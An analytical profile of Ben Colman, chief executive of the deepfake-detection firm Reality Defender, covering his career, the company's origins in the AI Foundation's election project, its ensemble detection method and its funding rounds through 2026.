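# Ben Colman: his career and the founding of Reality Defender

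## Education and work before Reality Defender

Ben Colman is the co-founder and chief executive of Reality Defender, a New York company that sells deepfake-detection software, mostly to large organisations. In April 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company did not sell directly to consumers and that it had bank customers scanning every incoming phone call (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2025). Before starting the company, he interned at Google, co-founded an online voting start-up and worked for about two years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

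A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something, or so that an invented person seems real. In his written testimony for the hearing, Colman (2024) described both works that mimic existing individuals and works that create entirely new ones. Speaking to the senators, he added a purpose, "to spread disinformation or commit fraud". The purpose matters more to a legislator than to an engineer, because software can search a recording for traces of AI but can't detect its maker's intent. A harmless film dub and a fraudulent phone call may therefore get the same score.

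Deepfake detection software estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered a recording or image. Another approach, called provenance, relies on marks that the maker of a file leaves in it, such as a watermark, a hidden signal that a program can read later. Colman objected at the hearing that people bent on fraud will use tools that leave no mark. Reality Defender therefore works from the file alone. Colman explained that the company never learns for certain whether a recording is genuine, so it reports a probability, such as 95 or 62 percent. The customer treats that number as one factor among many when deciding whether to block or flag something.

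A false positive is a genuine recording or image that a detector wrongly flags as fake. Rijul Gupta, who runs the rival firm Deep Media, said at the same hearing that it is critical to catch fakes without mislabelling real material. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls in a day, and ten of the callers use a cloned voice. A detector that catches all ten but also flags 1 percent of the genuine calls will raise about 1,010 alarms, roughly 1,000 of them about real customers. If the bank requires a higher score before it acts, it will bother fewer customers but let more fakes through.

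### Degrees and an internship

Colman has a bachelor's degree from Claremont McKenna College, in California, and an MBA from New York University's Stern School of Business. Three biographies of him list both degrees. One is from Reality Defender, one is the World Economic Forum's author's note to his *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, and one is from RANE, a risk-intelligence company that interviewed him for its podcast. RANE calls the MBA simply a master's. The biographies share so much wording that they probably come from one original, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate checks would be. Nothing contradicts them, but none gives a year for either degree.

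Colman's job at Google is harder to pin down because sources describe it differently. Reality Defender says he worked "with the partnerships team at Google", the World Economic Forum says he held "a role" there, and RANE says he was a graduate intern. In *Q&A with Ben Colman, Co-Founder and CEO of Reality Defender*, an interview Goldman Sachs published for its former employees in 2024, Colman recalled "building consumer privacy solutions as a Google Intern". All four descriptions can be true, since an intern on the partnerships team also holds a role at Google, but "intern" is the most specific and is the word Colman himself used.

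### PlaceAVote

While finishing at NYU and splitting his time between New York and San Francisco, Colman co-founded PlaceAVote, a company that wanted voters to instruct their representatives online. Engadget's *PlaceAVote wants to replace politicians with internet polls* (2014) reported that candidates for Congress would pledge to cast their votes in the House according to the results of an internet poll. As of that May, two candidates were already on the ballot in California, and 20 more were supposed to follow in 2016. A winning candidate would also have needed a way to give each constituent a private key, a secret code for use in voting.

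By April 2016 the company had dropped pledged candidates from its pitch. Its press release, republished by IVN as *Tech Startup PlaceAVote Launches Innovative Platform to Give People A Voice* (2016), announced web and mobile platforms on which users could read, debate and vote on bills before Congress. Sitting representatives could consult the results for their districts and vote along with them if they liked.

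PlaceAVote promised to verify each user's identity and to publish the results on a "blockchain-style" platform built on Ethereum. A blockchain is a record that many computers share. Each new batch of entries is mathematically tied to the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Ethereum is a blockchain that can also run programs. Publishing a vote count on a blockchain lets outsiders check that the count has not been changed. It does not establish that each voter is entitled to vote, so a company that uses one still needs a separate identity check.

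Colman told Goldman that PlaceAVote was "the first blockchain-based voting platform" and, a few answers later, made the narrower claim that it was "the first privacy-focused e-voting blockchain". The company made neither claim in its 2016 release. Ethereum's public network opened only in July 2015, more than a year after the two Californians had reached the ballot, so the system PlaceAVote ran during that campaign was not the one it announced in 2016.

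The release credits Colman and Luke Davis with founding the company in Los Angeles, but it quotes only Davis. By then Colman was working at Goldman Sachs.

### Goldman Sachs, 2015 to 2017

PlaceAVote had brought Colman into meetings with people from government, defence, intelligence and industry. His path to Goldman began at a lunch in San Francisco, where a former chief technology officer of the bank was meeting the founders of data-driven start-ups. Colman had never considered working there, but the lunch intrigued him, and he visited the New York office and had a series of informational interviews. No opening matched his experience until one came up in the office of the chief information officer.

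That office was part of Engineering, the bank's technology division. Part of the job was handling whatever the chief information officer, chief technology officer or chief information security officer urgently needed that day. The rest was strategic investment (taking stakes in companies whose technology was useful to the bank) and what Goldman called technology commercialisation.

Colman describes commercialising cybersecurity as making money from what the bank's engineers could do. He would gather engineers, people with doctorates and project managers to build a proof of concept, a rough version that tests whether an idea works. He would then take it to the teams that dealt with clients and help turn it into a product. The office also handled open-source software and the bank's part in industry consortia, and it helped the investment bankers with important clients in technology, media and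 telecoms. By his estimate, nine in ten of those clients were already selling technology to Goldman, so someone in Colman's job could deal with the same company as both supplier and client.

Colman's seniority at Goldman is less clear, because neither Reality Defender's biography nor his own account gives a job title. The biography describes him as leading cybersecurity commercialisation. His own account is a little more modest. He said each member of the team took a field, and his were cybersecurity and distributed ledgers, a type of shared record that includes blockchains. He also spoke of "spearheading collaborative work" in support of commercialisation and investment. Both accounts could be accurate, since he could have led work on cybersecurity without running a department.

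Colman's desk was directly in front of Phil Venables, then the chief information security officer, and less than ten feet from the offices of the other two chiefs. Colman calls working near Venables a masterclass. One lesson he took from it was that a bank should engage a new supplier early, while it can still influence what the supplier builds. As a supplier himself, he has since let banks try Reality Defender's early features.

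With Michael Aiello, the security chief of Goldman's consumer bank, Colman also worked on FinID, a proposed single sign-on for all consumer banks. Single sign-on lets a customer use one trusted account to log in to many services, much as a Google account can be used on many unrelated websites. Customers would have had fewer passwords to remember, but a thief who obtained the one login might have been able to get into all their bank accounts. Colman and Aiello worked out a method for handling credentials and personal data that was meant to protect both customers and banks from fraud. Colman recalled that Goldman's leaders were intrigued, but that FinID was "just a thought exercise at the time".

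### The voice-authentication tests

The episode most relevant to Reality Defender began with the same push into consumer banking. Goldman was looking at voice authentication, which lets a bank recognise customers by the way they speak. Such a system typically stores measurements from a recording of the customer's voice and compares the caller's speech with them on a later call. It must check both that the voice matches the stored one and that it comes from a living person rather than a loudspeaker or a computer.

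The bank tried products from several vendors. Colman told Goldman Sachs that some of them would at times "mistakenly recognize a computer-generated voice as a real voice". AI voice cloning was not yet in wide use, so the testers relied mainly on software that the film and games industries used to create avatars and virtual humans. Venables had pushed his staff to think two steps ahead, and the obvious next question was what would happen once fraudsters could get better tools of the same kind.

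Colman's story is plausible but weak evidence. He did not name the vendors or say how many trials or failures there were. He also did not claim that anyone had imitated a particular customer well enough to get into an account, and a product that mistakes a synthetic voice for a human one may still reject it for not matching the customer's. He was recalling events from about seven years earlier, and he now sells a remedy for the problem he describes. Goldman's decision to publish the story gives it some weight, since the bank could have objected, but an alumni interview is weaker evidence than a test report.

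Colman called the tests at Goldman "a turning point" but said they sparked only one of many insights behind the company. That same year, he gave the senators a different reason, saying that he and his colleagues had built Reality Defender after seeing what disinformation did to people they loved. The two motives are compatible, and each suited its audience.

### How long he spent at Goldman and Google

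Opening the 2024 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said Colman "had 10 years at Goldman Sachs and Google". That figure is hard to reconcile with anything else on record. Goldman says it employed him from 2015 to 2017, which is just under three years at most. He would therefore have needed at least seven years at Google, where Colman says he was an intern.

The words are Blumenthal's, and where he or his staff got the ten-year figure is unknown. The preceding sentence in the official record is visibly garbled. It describes Reality Defender as a company that has been detecting deepfakes, "and data science, for over 15 years", although Goldman dates its founding to 2021. Colman's standard biography mentions 15 years spent scaling companies "at the intersection of cybersecurity and data science", so the introduction looks like a shortened version of it with some words missing. The ten-year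 figure may have come from the same error, but none of the three biographies contains it, and the problem with the preceding sentence does not prove that this one is garbled too.

In his oral statement, Colman called himself "a long-time cybersecurity professional" but did not say how long he had held either job. Later, before praising Google's policy of making uploaders declare AI-generated material, he disclosed that he was "a Google alum". He neither repeated nor corrected the ten-year figure, and his written testimony mentions neither employer.

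Goldman's dates deserve the most weight because they come from the employer and introduce an interview with Colman. For Google, the best evidence is his own word "intern". He could conceivably have returned there for longer, but when he told Goldman about his work in cybersecurity, he listed Google first, then PlaceAVote, then the bank, with no return to Google. The evidence best fits about two years at Goldman and an internship at Google.

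### From 2017 to 2021

Colman left Goldman in 2017, and the bank dates the founding of Reality Defender to about four years later. His published biographies don't say what he did in between. They credit him with having "scaled multiple companies" over the past 15 years but name only Reality Defender. PlaceAVote is presumably another. Counted back from 2024, when he testified, the 15 years begin in 2009 and include the end of his business degree and all his time as a Goldman employee. Between his departure from Goldman and the founding of his company, the AI Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that was part company and part nonprofit, was already running a project called Reality Defender.

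## From a nonprofit election project to a company

The AI Foundation announced Reality Defender 2020, or RD2020, in November 2019, a year before the US presidential election. The service would check suspicious videos for campaigns, journalists, fact-checkers and social media platforms, and the foundation promised it would be non-partisan and non-commercial. The foundation's nonprofit half, which worked to protect people from the harm AI could do, ran RD2020. Its commercial half built digital people and aimed to give everyone an AI that shared their values and goals.

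The name Reality Defender probably predates the election project. An entry in LittleSis, a public database of ties between organisations, titled *Reality Defender and AI Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*, has a start date of 2017. It describes a program that ran while a person browsed the web, scanning each image and video for signs of fakery much as antivirus software scans files.

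RD2020 worked differently, because a person had to send in the video. A journalist or campaign worker uploaded it to a web page, several algorithms analysed it, and the foundation returned a report summarising the results within minutes. If the algorithms detected manipulation or gave an inconclusive result, forensic researchers and fact-checkers examined the video and produced a fuller report. Neither report included speculation about why anyone had altered the video. This process saved the experts' time, but they would never have seen a fake that the algorithms rated as authentic with high confidence.

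The foundation drew on university research for its detectors. It had invested early in FaceForensics, a project at the Technical University of Munich whose manipulated videos other researchers used to train and test detectors. It also partnered with the University of California, Berkeley, where Hany Farid is a professor. Farid sat on the board of the foundation's nonprofit, alongside Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, and the venture capitalist Cyan Banister.

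Microsoft joined in September 2020. Two of its executives, Burt and Horvitz, announced Video Authenticator in *New steps to combat disinformation*. The tool estimated the chance that a photo or video had been artificially manipulated, and could update that estimate for each frame as a video played. It looked for the boundary where a fake face had been blended into the picture, and for slight fading or grey patches that a viewer might miss. At first, news outlets and campaigns could get it only through RD2020. Burt and Horvitz wrote that all AI detection methods sometimes fail. They expected deepfakes to beat conventional detectors eventually, but thought the tools could help in the coming election.

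It is hard to judge how well RD2020 worked. WIRED tried a prototype that November and got mixed results. Others had trouble detecting deepfakes too. WIRED reported that the winner of Facebook's contest for deepfake detectors had missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection.

The service had little to do during the election. In *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a customer profile published by Amazon Web Services, Colman recalled realising "that there were no deepfakes in the 2020 election". He could not have known that from the service, which checked only what people sent in. WIRED's conclusion that deepfakes had not swarmed the election is safer.

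### When Colman joined

Neither the foundation's 2019 announcement nor Microsoft's in 2020 names Colman. The best evidence that he was at the nonprofit is *Tracking the Next 40 Days of Election Deepfakes* (Colman, 2024), in which he recalled the efforts of "our then-small team" there in 2020. He also told AWS that "we" had started the work before the election. He did not give a month or a job title in either account.

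The only title on record comes from Nyne, a website that compiles career histories. It lists Colman as "Director" at the AI Foundation and "Chief Defender" at Reality Defender, with no dates. According to Nyne, he was also chief executive of a company called Covertix, which was acquired in 2018. That would fill part of the gap after Goldman, but an undated profile on this kind of site is weak evidence. Colman was probably working on RD2020 at some point in 2020, though he may have joined before or after its launch, and "Director" could describe several different jobs.

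### The three founders

Both of his co-founders worked on digital people at the foundation, and their careers are easier to follow. Ali Shahriyari was the foundation's director of product. According to Reality Defender's *Ali Shahriyari*, he developed Digital Deepak, a phone app built around a replica of the wellness author Deepak Chopra. He has bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles. The Org's *Ali Shahriyari*, a career summary on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists him at the software firm Originate from 2007 to 2019, then at the foundation, and at Reality Defender from August 2021 as chief technology officer.

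Gaurav Bharaj was the researcher of the three. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Harvard in 2017 and spent two years at Technicolor, where he worked on reconstructing 3D faces from video. *Alumni profile*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), dates his move to the AI Foundation to 2019. He was vice-president of research there and led the work on virtual humans, according to Reality Defender's *Gaurav Bharaj*. He became the new company's chief scientist, and for two years he was also chief scientific officer of Flawless AI, which sells AI software for editing films. He saw no contradiction between the two roles, and told Harvard that AI "is just another tool".

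Colman brought experience with banks and with selling technology to them. Maginative's October 2023 trade report, *Reality Defender Raises $15M to Detect AI-Generated Content*, calls him a former Goldman Sachs vice-president. That is a middle rank at American investment banks, so he is less likely to have run a department.

Most sources date the company to 2021, among them Goldman Sachs, Harvard and Y Combinator's *Reality Defender*. Shahriyari's start date narrows that to around August. But Maginative reported that the company had "pivoted from nonprofit status last year", which would mean 2022. Most likely, the founders set up the company in 2021 and began raising money the next year, when they joined the winter 2022 group of Y Combinator, a Californian programme that gives young companies a little money and training in return for shares. The year 2021 is much better supported, although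 the sources for it may all have got the date from the company and none of them gives a date of incorporation.

### The launch on Hacker News

In March 2022 the founders introduced the company on Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site for programmers. The *Launch HN* post, by the user bpcrd, opened with a greeting from "Ben, Gaurav and Ali". They offered a website and an API, which let a customer's own software send files for checking. Customers would get a risk score and a PDF report. RD2020 had asked for videos, but the new service also took audio and still images.

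The founders said that a trial version had drawn hundreds of requests for access from governments, companies and researchers. Early users had sent them Russian disinformation about Ukraine, a fake recording of a bank executive asking for a wire transfer, and a video of Malaysian government leaders behaving scandalously. Others had sent pornography in which the performers had made themselves look younger, and dating profiles with AI-generated pictures. The post names no customer, so these cases are better evidence of what the founders wanted the product to do than of how well it worked. The most popular uses by then were checking the identity of new bank customers, catching voice fraud, and moderating posts on social media and dating sites.

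The founders were testing a monthly subscription that began with a 30-day pilot and had a minimum of 250 files. They did not publish a price. The minimum suited a bank or a platform better than a reporter with one doubtful clip, the kind of user RD2020 had served.

They were less careful about their own credentials. They described a team with doctorates and master's degrees "in data science" from Harvard, NYU and UCLA, but Bharaj's and Shahriyari's degrees are in computer science, and Colman's is an MBA. They also claimed experience at the CIA and the Department of Defense, which none of the three men's published career histories includes. They may have meant the experience of other team members, or the research that Colman says he has done for government groups. They also mentioned the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, where Shahriyari worked as a software consultant.

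That July, Reality Defender published its own version of the pitch, *Defending Reality from Today's Technological Fictions* (2022). It described the same subscription and 30-day trial but made a bolder claim, that journalists could now verify material "with absolute certainty". No detector can offer that, and Colman later said in a podcast interview, VentureFuel's *Re-Release* (2025), that the company's highest confidence level was 99 percent.

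### Many detectors instead of one

The founders' main technical claim was that no single detector would stay effective for long. bpcrd argued that Facebook, Microsoft and others were looking for "one model to rule them all" while the makers of deepfakes kept changing their methods. The founders compared this to antivirus software, where no one model catches every kind of attack. They had therefore trained an ensemble of detectors, each designed to detect a different feature, and combined their scores into one.

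Suppose a bank receives a video in which its finance director asks for a payment. One detector examines the edges of the face and estimates a 92 percent chance of manipulation. Another analyses the voice and estimates 35 percent, and a third checks whether the lips match the sound and estimates 80 percent. The simple average is 69 percent.

Now suppose the engineers have tested all three detectors on files whose origin they know, and the face detector was right most often. They give it half the weight, the lip detector 30 percent and the voice detector 20 percent. The combined score is 0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 35, or 77 percent. If the bank holds every payment that scores above 70, whether the money goes out depends on the weights. The example also shows why the founders wanted several detectors. If the forger put a false face on a real recording of the director, a bank that checked only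 the voice would have paid.

When a new kind of fake appears, engineers can add a detector for it and adjust the weights without rebuilding the rest. But an ensemble helps only if its detectors make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss one fake in five, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same fake less than 1 percent of the time. If they learned from the same examples, they may all miss the same fakes, and the ensemble is then little better than one detector. This was a risk for RD2020 because Microsoft had built Video Authenticator with a public dataset from FaceForensics++, a successor to the Munich project in which the foundation had invested.

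The founders told Hacker News that they had reached this approach after investigating why nobody had a reliable detector. The company had inherited the idea of an ensemble from RD2020, though not necessarily the software. In 2019 the foundation was already combining its own detection methods with those of its partners and reporting the findings of several algorithms together. The launch post lists Microsoft and Berkeley, both part of the RD2020 effort, among the collaborators whose models the company was using.

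The company's plan to pay for outside models looks new. The founders said dozens of researchers were contributing work for testing. If a researcher's model met the company's baseline scores, the researcher would receive a share of revenue for as long as the model kept performing. The company could add detectors without hiring everyone who built them, and contributors had a reason to keep their models up to date. The founders did not publish the percentage, the baseline or the number of researchers they had paid.

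The July version still invited outside models but left out the revenue share, and it is unclear how long the offer lasted. By October 2023, Maginative was describing the models as proprietary. A slide in *Press Kit* (Steinhardt, 2025), by the company's head of communications, still calls Reality Defender "An Ensemble of AI Models".

### Where the idea came from

Colman and his co-founders have explained the company's origin in at least four ways. One is the voice-authentication tests at Goldman Sachs. Colman had mentioned only tests by the bank's own staff when he spoke to Goldman Sachs, but he told VentureFuel that the bank he worked for "was faced with a number of different voice-based fraud attacks". The version the bank published is the safer one, though both could have happened.

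On Hacker News, the founders instead began their account of the company's origins with Digital Deepak. According to promotional material carried by Digital Media Net, the replica would answer questions about well-being, give personal advice and lead daily meditations. The founders wrote that it had been "surprisingly simple" to make and was alarmingly realistic, so they looked for software that could tell it from the real man. They expected the search to last no longer than a coffee break. After a week they had found nothing reliable, and they decided to build a detector themselves.

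This story leaves out the AI Foundation. Shahriyari and Bharaj both joined the foundation in 2019, and by that November it was publicly launching a detection service with partners in Munich and Berkeley. In its October 2020 newsletter, the AI Foundation (2020) reported both the Microsoft partnership and the first private users of Digital Deepak. The replica may well have convinced the two engineers that detection mattered, but it can't have been the start of Reality Defender if LittleSis has the right date for the project. No source says what Colman did on Digital Deepak, although the post uses "we" throughout.

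The account Bharaj gave Harvard fits the dates more easily. He said his team at the foundation was building very lifelike avatars, saw that the technology would lead to malicious uses, and began researching how to protect people from them. They didn't have to work out how to sell it until after the basic research.

Colman usually starts with the nonprofit, and this is the best documented of the four accounts, since the foundation's announcement dates from 2019. In *Ben Colman's Congressional Testimony on Election Deepfakes*, Colman (2024) gave a more personal reason, the harm to "our loved ones". He described no particular incident, so nobody can check it, but because it is a motive, it does not conflict with the dates in the other accounts.

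All four accounts of the company's origin can be partly true. Colman could have learned of the problem at Goldman, and Shahriyari and Bharaj through the avatars. The three most likely came together at the nonprofit. But these can't all be the beginning, and the launch post comes closest to describing Digital Deepak that way.

### What passed from the foundation to the company

The foundation's announcement suggests that Reality Defender began within the foundation, not as a separate organization. RD2020 was a project of the foundation's nonprofit and ran on a platform that the foundation had developed and maintained. The foundation was also already using Reality Defender as a trademark. Colman has described Reality Defender in 2020 as "still a non-profit organization", which implies that the same organization later changed its legal form. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, more accurately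 describes Reality Defender as "born out of The AI Foundation" and says it became a company in 2021. The company's current account, *Company and Culture*, mentions "a nonprofit research initiative" without naming the foundation.

The terms of the handover are unknown. The foundation may have sold the name and software, licensed them or given them away, or the founders may have taken the name and written new code. It is also unclear whether the foundation received shares. In 2025 the AI Foundation still listed the company in its *Portfolio*. An investor's portfolio normally consists of companies it partly owns, but this one also includes the foundation's own app, Digital Deepak, so the listing doesn't prove that the foundation has a stake.

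## Funding rounds and investors, 2022 to 2026

Reality Defender most likely raised about $35 million between 2022 and October 2024, based on its announcements. Four more investors have bought stakes since then without disclosing the amounts. Several of the later investors also use the company's software or plan to sell it to their own clients.

A seed round is the first sizeable sum a start-up raises from outside investors, usually to build a product and find customers. A Series A is a start-up's first large round of venture capital. The lead investor negotiates the terms of a round, usually puts in the most money and often takes a seat on the board. A strategic investor is a company that buys shares partly because it wants to use or resell the start-up's product.

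### Early money around Y Combinator

The company's earliest funding is poorly documented. Y Combinator invested when the founders joined its winter 2022 group. By that April, an investment network called Gaingels was collecting money for a stake, according to a notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator. The SEC's *Form D* (2022) lists the filer as Gaingels Reality Defender LLC, of Burlington, Vermont. Networks like Gaingels often set up a separate company for each investment so that many people can pool their money while the start-up gains only one new shareholder.

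A Form D reports a sale of securities not registered with the SEC. According to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice*, it is due within 15 days of the first investor's binding commitment. If Gaingels met that deadline, the first investor in its vehicle committed no earlier than about the second week of April, a few weeks after the launch on Hacker News. Because the filing covers stakes in the Gaingels vehicle rather than shares in Reality Defender, it is good evidence that Gaingels meant to invest but does not show how much it put in.

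Parsers VC's database entry, *Reality Defender (YC W22)*, lists two more investors: New North Ventures, with no date, and Amino Capital, dated March 2024. Neither firm appears in the company's announcements of its funding rounds. The entry also dates Y Combinator's investment to July 2022, months after the founders launched in its winter 2022 group, so its dates are not very reliable.

In October 2023, Maginative reported that the $15 million Series A had brought Reality Defender's funding since it stopped being a nonprofit to "over $17 million". This suggests that the company had raised a little over $2 million before the Series A. That amount would not include anything the AI Foundation spent on the project.

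### DCVC and the first $15 million

On 17 October 2023, Reality Defender announced a $15 million Series A led by DCVC, a venture capital firm that backs companies built on difficult science or engineering (Reality Defender, 2023). The company also listed Comcast, ex/ante, the Partnership Fund for New York City, Rackhouse Venture Capital and AI Grant, a programme run by the technology investor Nat Friedman. Maginative named another investor, Parameter Ventures, which the company did not list. It reported that the money was for expanding the team and improving the detection models.

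In DCVC's *The next cybersecurity battleground*, partner Ali Tamaseb explained the firm's investment. He cited fraud, including a case in which criminals used a fake voice to persuade a Japanese company's branch manager to transfer $35 million. He also cited Gabon in 2019, where many people took a genuine video of the president for a deepfake and their suspicion sparked a coup attempt. A detector that could reliably confirm that footage is real would have been useful there, though people who distrust their government may also distrust its software.

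Tamaseb shared the doubt about watermarks that Colman later raised with the senators. Tamaseb also cited a research firm's estimate that spending on deepfake detection had been $3.86 billion in 2020 and was growing by 42 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached about $11 billion in 2023. That seems too high for a field in which a company calling itself the premier platform had just raised $15 million, so the estimate probably covers much more than deepfake detection software.

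Tamaseb based his case for the company itself on its technology and on Colman. DCVC considered the product the best it had seen for screening content, and Tamaseb singled out the ensemble. He also praised Colman for explaining deepfakes to business and government. DCVC was therefore backing Colman partly as a public advocate, six months before he testified in the Senate.

DCVC had already invested in companies that make generative AI, and Tamaseb described Reality Defender as "a counterweight" on the side of safety. But both kinds of investment benefit financially if generative AI spreads, because its makers prosper and more customers need a way to detect its output.

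The testing is the weakest part of the case. Tamaseb wrote that "our own tests" had shown great accuracy from very little material, "just a few characters of text or frames of video". DCVC published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many files it tested, what share of the fakes the software caught or how often it flagged genuine material. The claim about text is also hard to believe, because a person and a chatbot can write the same few characters, such as "Yes, thanks". Tamaseb added that some very large organisations had also tested the product, but he did not name them or give their results.

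DCVC's decision to invest again in 2024 is better evidence of its confidence, because Tamaseb was on the board by then and could see much more of the business than an outsider could. It is still not conclusive, since early investors often join later rounds to keep their share of the company from shrinking.

### The extension of October 2024

On 22 October 2024, Reality Defender (2024) announced an expanded Series A, which reopened the earlier round to more investors instead of starting a Series B. Illuminate Financial, a venture capital firm that specialises in financial technology, led the expansion. Booz Allen Ventures, IBM Ventures, the Jefferies Family Office and Accenture joined it, and existing investors DCVC, the Partnership Fund and Y Combinator put in more money.

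Alexander Ross, a partner at Illuminate, joined the board and said the firm would use its industry network to speed up sales. Colman said the investment would help the company reach beyond the call centres of the largest banks. In a separate post, *Reality Defender Expands Series A with New Investors*, he wrote that the company was enlarging its team and improving its platform, but he gave no amount or budget.

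Two of the new investors, the consulting firm Accenture (2024) and the large US government contractor Booz Allen (2024), published their own announcements. Both described their investments as strategic and did not disclose the terms. Booz Allen announced its investment on 20 November, four weeks after the others, but it was part of the same $33 million round. Reality Defender had already named Booz Allen's venture arm as an investor in October, and Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's venture arm invests in deepfake prevention company* (2024) placed the investment in that round.

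### How much the company has raised

Published totals for Reality Defender's funding differ by $15 million. Two databases, Parsers VC and Startup Intros (*Series A funding round for Reality Defender raising $33M in October 2024*), list $48 million, which Parsers VC breaks down into $15 million in 2023 and $33 million in 2024. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Reality Defender Raise?* lists a single $33 million round, with investors from both years under it.

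Sources differ on whether the $33 million includes the first $15 million. SecurityWeek's *Reality Defender Banks $33M to Tackle AI-Generated Deepfakes* called the $33 million "new capital", which would make it additional. The company's own wording suggests that the first $15 million is included. It announced that it had expanded its Series A, "securing a total of $33 million in capital investment". The trade site Biometric Update took this to mean the whole enlarged round, and its article *Reality Defender expands series A to $33M, integrated by Accenture* described the money from 2023 as the round's "initial portion".

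On that reading, the new money in 2024 was $18 million ($33 million minus $15 million). Adding the $2 million or so from before the Series A brings the total to just over $35 million. The company has not announced this number, which is inferred from Maginative's figure and the company's wording. The word "total" might also cover everything raised since the company's founding, which would make both sums slightly smaller.

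| What the $33 million covers | New money in 2024 | Total by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Series A, both parts | $18 million | Just over $35 million |
| Everything since the founding | Just under $16 million | $33 million |
| Only the money added in 2024 | $33 million | Just over $50 million |

The company's statement refers to the Series A, so the best estimate of the total raised is $35 million, though $33 million is possible. The databases' figure of $48 million doesn't match any of these readings. Even if all $33 million had been new, the total including the early money would have passed $50 million.

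These figures don't show what the company is worth or how much of it Colman still owns. Reality Defender has not published a valuation for any round, and Startup Intros leaves that field blank. The $15 million invested in 2023 would have bought 20 percent of the company if investors had valued it at $60 million before the investment, or a third if they had valued it at $30 million.

### BNY, Samsung Next, Fusion Fund and KPMG

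In April 2025 the company added three investors: BNY, the New York bank; Samsung Next, an investment arm of the electronics company; and Fusion Fund, a venture capital firm. In *Reality Defender Secures Strategic Investments from BNY, Samsung Next, and Fusion Fund*, Colman said that BNY had expertise in financial security, Samsung Next would bring global reach, and Fusion Fund had experience in AI. He called all three investments strategic, although the word fits a venture capital firm less well than it fits the other two.

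The terms were again undisclosed, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender secures new investments, wins innovation challenge*. Colman told the press that the money would let the company "scale our technology during a time of heightened deepfake volatility". He had used the same words about Accenture six months earlier, so they give little indication of what these investors in particular would change.

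KPMG LLP, the American arm of the accounting and consulting network, invested in September 2026. Umesh (2026), in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*, reported that it took a minority stake on undisclosed terms and would add deepfake detection to its cybersecurity and fraud-prevention services. The stake could be any size below half of the shares.

KPMG may have bought new shares from Reality Defender or existing ones from an earlier investor. Only new shares would have brought the company money. Burt's (2026) headline, *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*, suggests that KPMG bought new shares, since money paid to an earlier investor wouldn't fund the company's hiring. The purchase was fairly routine for KPMG. Its venture arm had already bought minority stakes in Fieldguide, Ema, Wokelo and Rhino.AI, according to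 International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG acquires stake in AI powered tax incentive platform Incentify*.

Reality Defender had announced no later round by early December 2026. It has probably raised $35 million plus whatever the four newest investors paid the company. That total may have reached $48 million, but only by coincidence.

### Investors who are also customers or resellers

Colman knew this kind of deal from the investor's side, having worked at Goldman Sachs. Some of Reality Defender's investors worked with the company before they bought shares. Comcast invested after the company had been through LIFT Labs, a start-up programme run by Comcast NBCUniversal. Accenture invested after the company had completed the FinTech Innovation Lab New York, a 12-week programme that Accenture runs with the Partnership Fund, another shareholder. In 2025, Reality Defender took part in a BNY programme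 in which start-ups spent six months working alongside the bank's teams.

These investors could evaluate the product better than most venture capitalists can. A bank's fraud team can test a detector on the kinds of calls it receives, and it knows what a missed fake would cost. Several of the investors then found a use for the software. Accenture said it planned to build it into its deepfake protection service and its call-centre product, and KPMG has similar plans. AWS lists both Accenture and Booz Allen among the organisations that Reality Defender serves. Comcast's link is looser. In October 2023, Vator named NBC, which Comcast owned, as one of Reality Defender's partners.

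All of this is decent evidence of demand, but the investors' praise is still not independent. Booz Allen called the product "a proven solution" without citing a test. It owns shares that gain value if others believe the claim, and it hopes to offer the technology to its clients. Accenture stands to gain in the same two ways.

When Reality Defender announced the 2024 extension, it cited Accenture's research as evidence that deepfakes were a growing danger. Accenture's researchers had reported that trade in deepfake tools on major dark-web forums rose 223 percent in a year, and that high-quality fake video sold for up to $20,000 a minute. SecurityWeek repeated both figures. They may be right, but Accenture was investing in Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection.

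Investment can also make sales look stronger than they are. If a consulting firm invests $2 million and then spends $500,000 a year on the software, its first four years of fees only return its investment. Neither Reality Defender nor its investors have disclosed the size of any such contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's revenue comes from its shareholders.

A customer with no stake in Reality Defender is therefore more persuasive evidence that its software works. AWS names JPMorgan as a customer. The claim comes from a marketing page, and AWS sells Reality Defender its computing power, but the bank is not among the investors that Reality Defender has announced.

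## Colman as chief executive and public witness

Colman has limited Reality Defender to detection. He told senators in April 2024 that it did not work with watermarking or personal data, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The two rival chief executives who testified with him had built software that makes fakes as well as detectors. Zohaib Ahmed's Resemble AI sold synthetic voices, and Rijul Gupta's Deep Media kept its generators in-house to train its detectors. Colman therefore had no generator to promote, but his company also had no other business to rely on if customers decided they didn't need a detector.

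In 2023 the company added live voice checks, which let a bank screen a caller during the call. By the time of the hearing, Colman was describing large banks, government groups and media organisations as customers. Gupta told the senators that Reality Defender worked closely with financial services and telecoms, while Deep Media worked with online platforms.

In 2025 Reality Defender opened a public API with 50 free scans a month. Three years earlier, its smallest subscription had covered 250 files. Fifty scans are enough for a reporter or programmer to try the service, but a bank would use them up in minutes. In *Bennett Morrison Joins Reality Defender as VP of Product*, Lisle, the chief technology officer, wrote that the company had long concentrated on protecting important communication channels and now had to become a layer of trust "for the entire internet". So far, though, its best-documented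 customers are large organisations.

### Who runs the company

By November 2026 Colman was the only founder still in management. Reality Defender listed 15 people in its leadership that month, with Colman as chief executive and Alex Lisle as chief technology officer. Shahriyari and Bharaj were on its advisory council.

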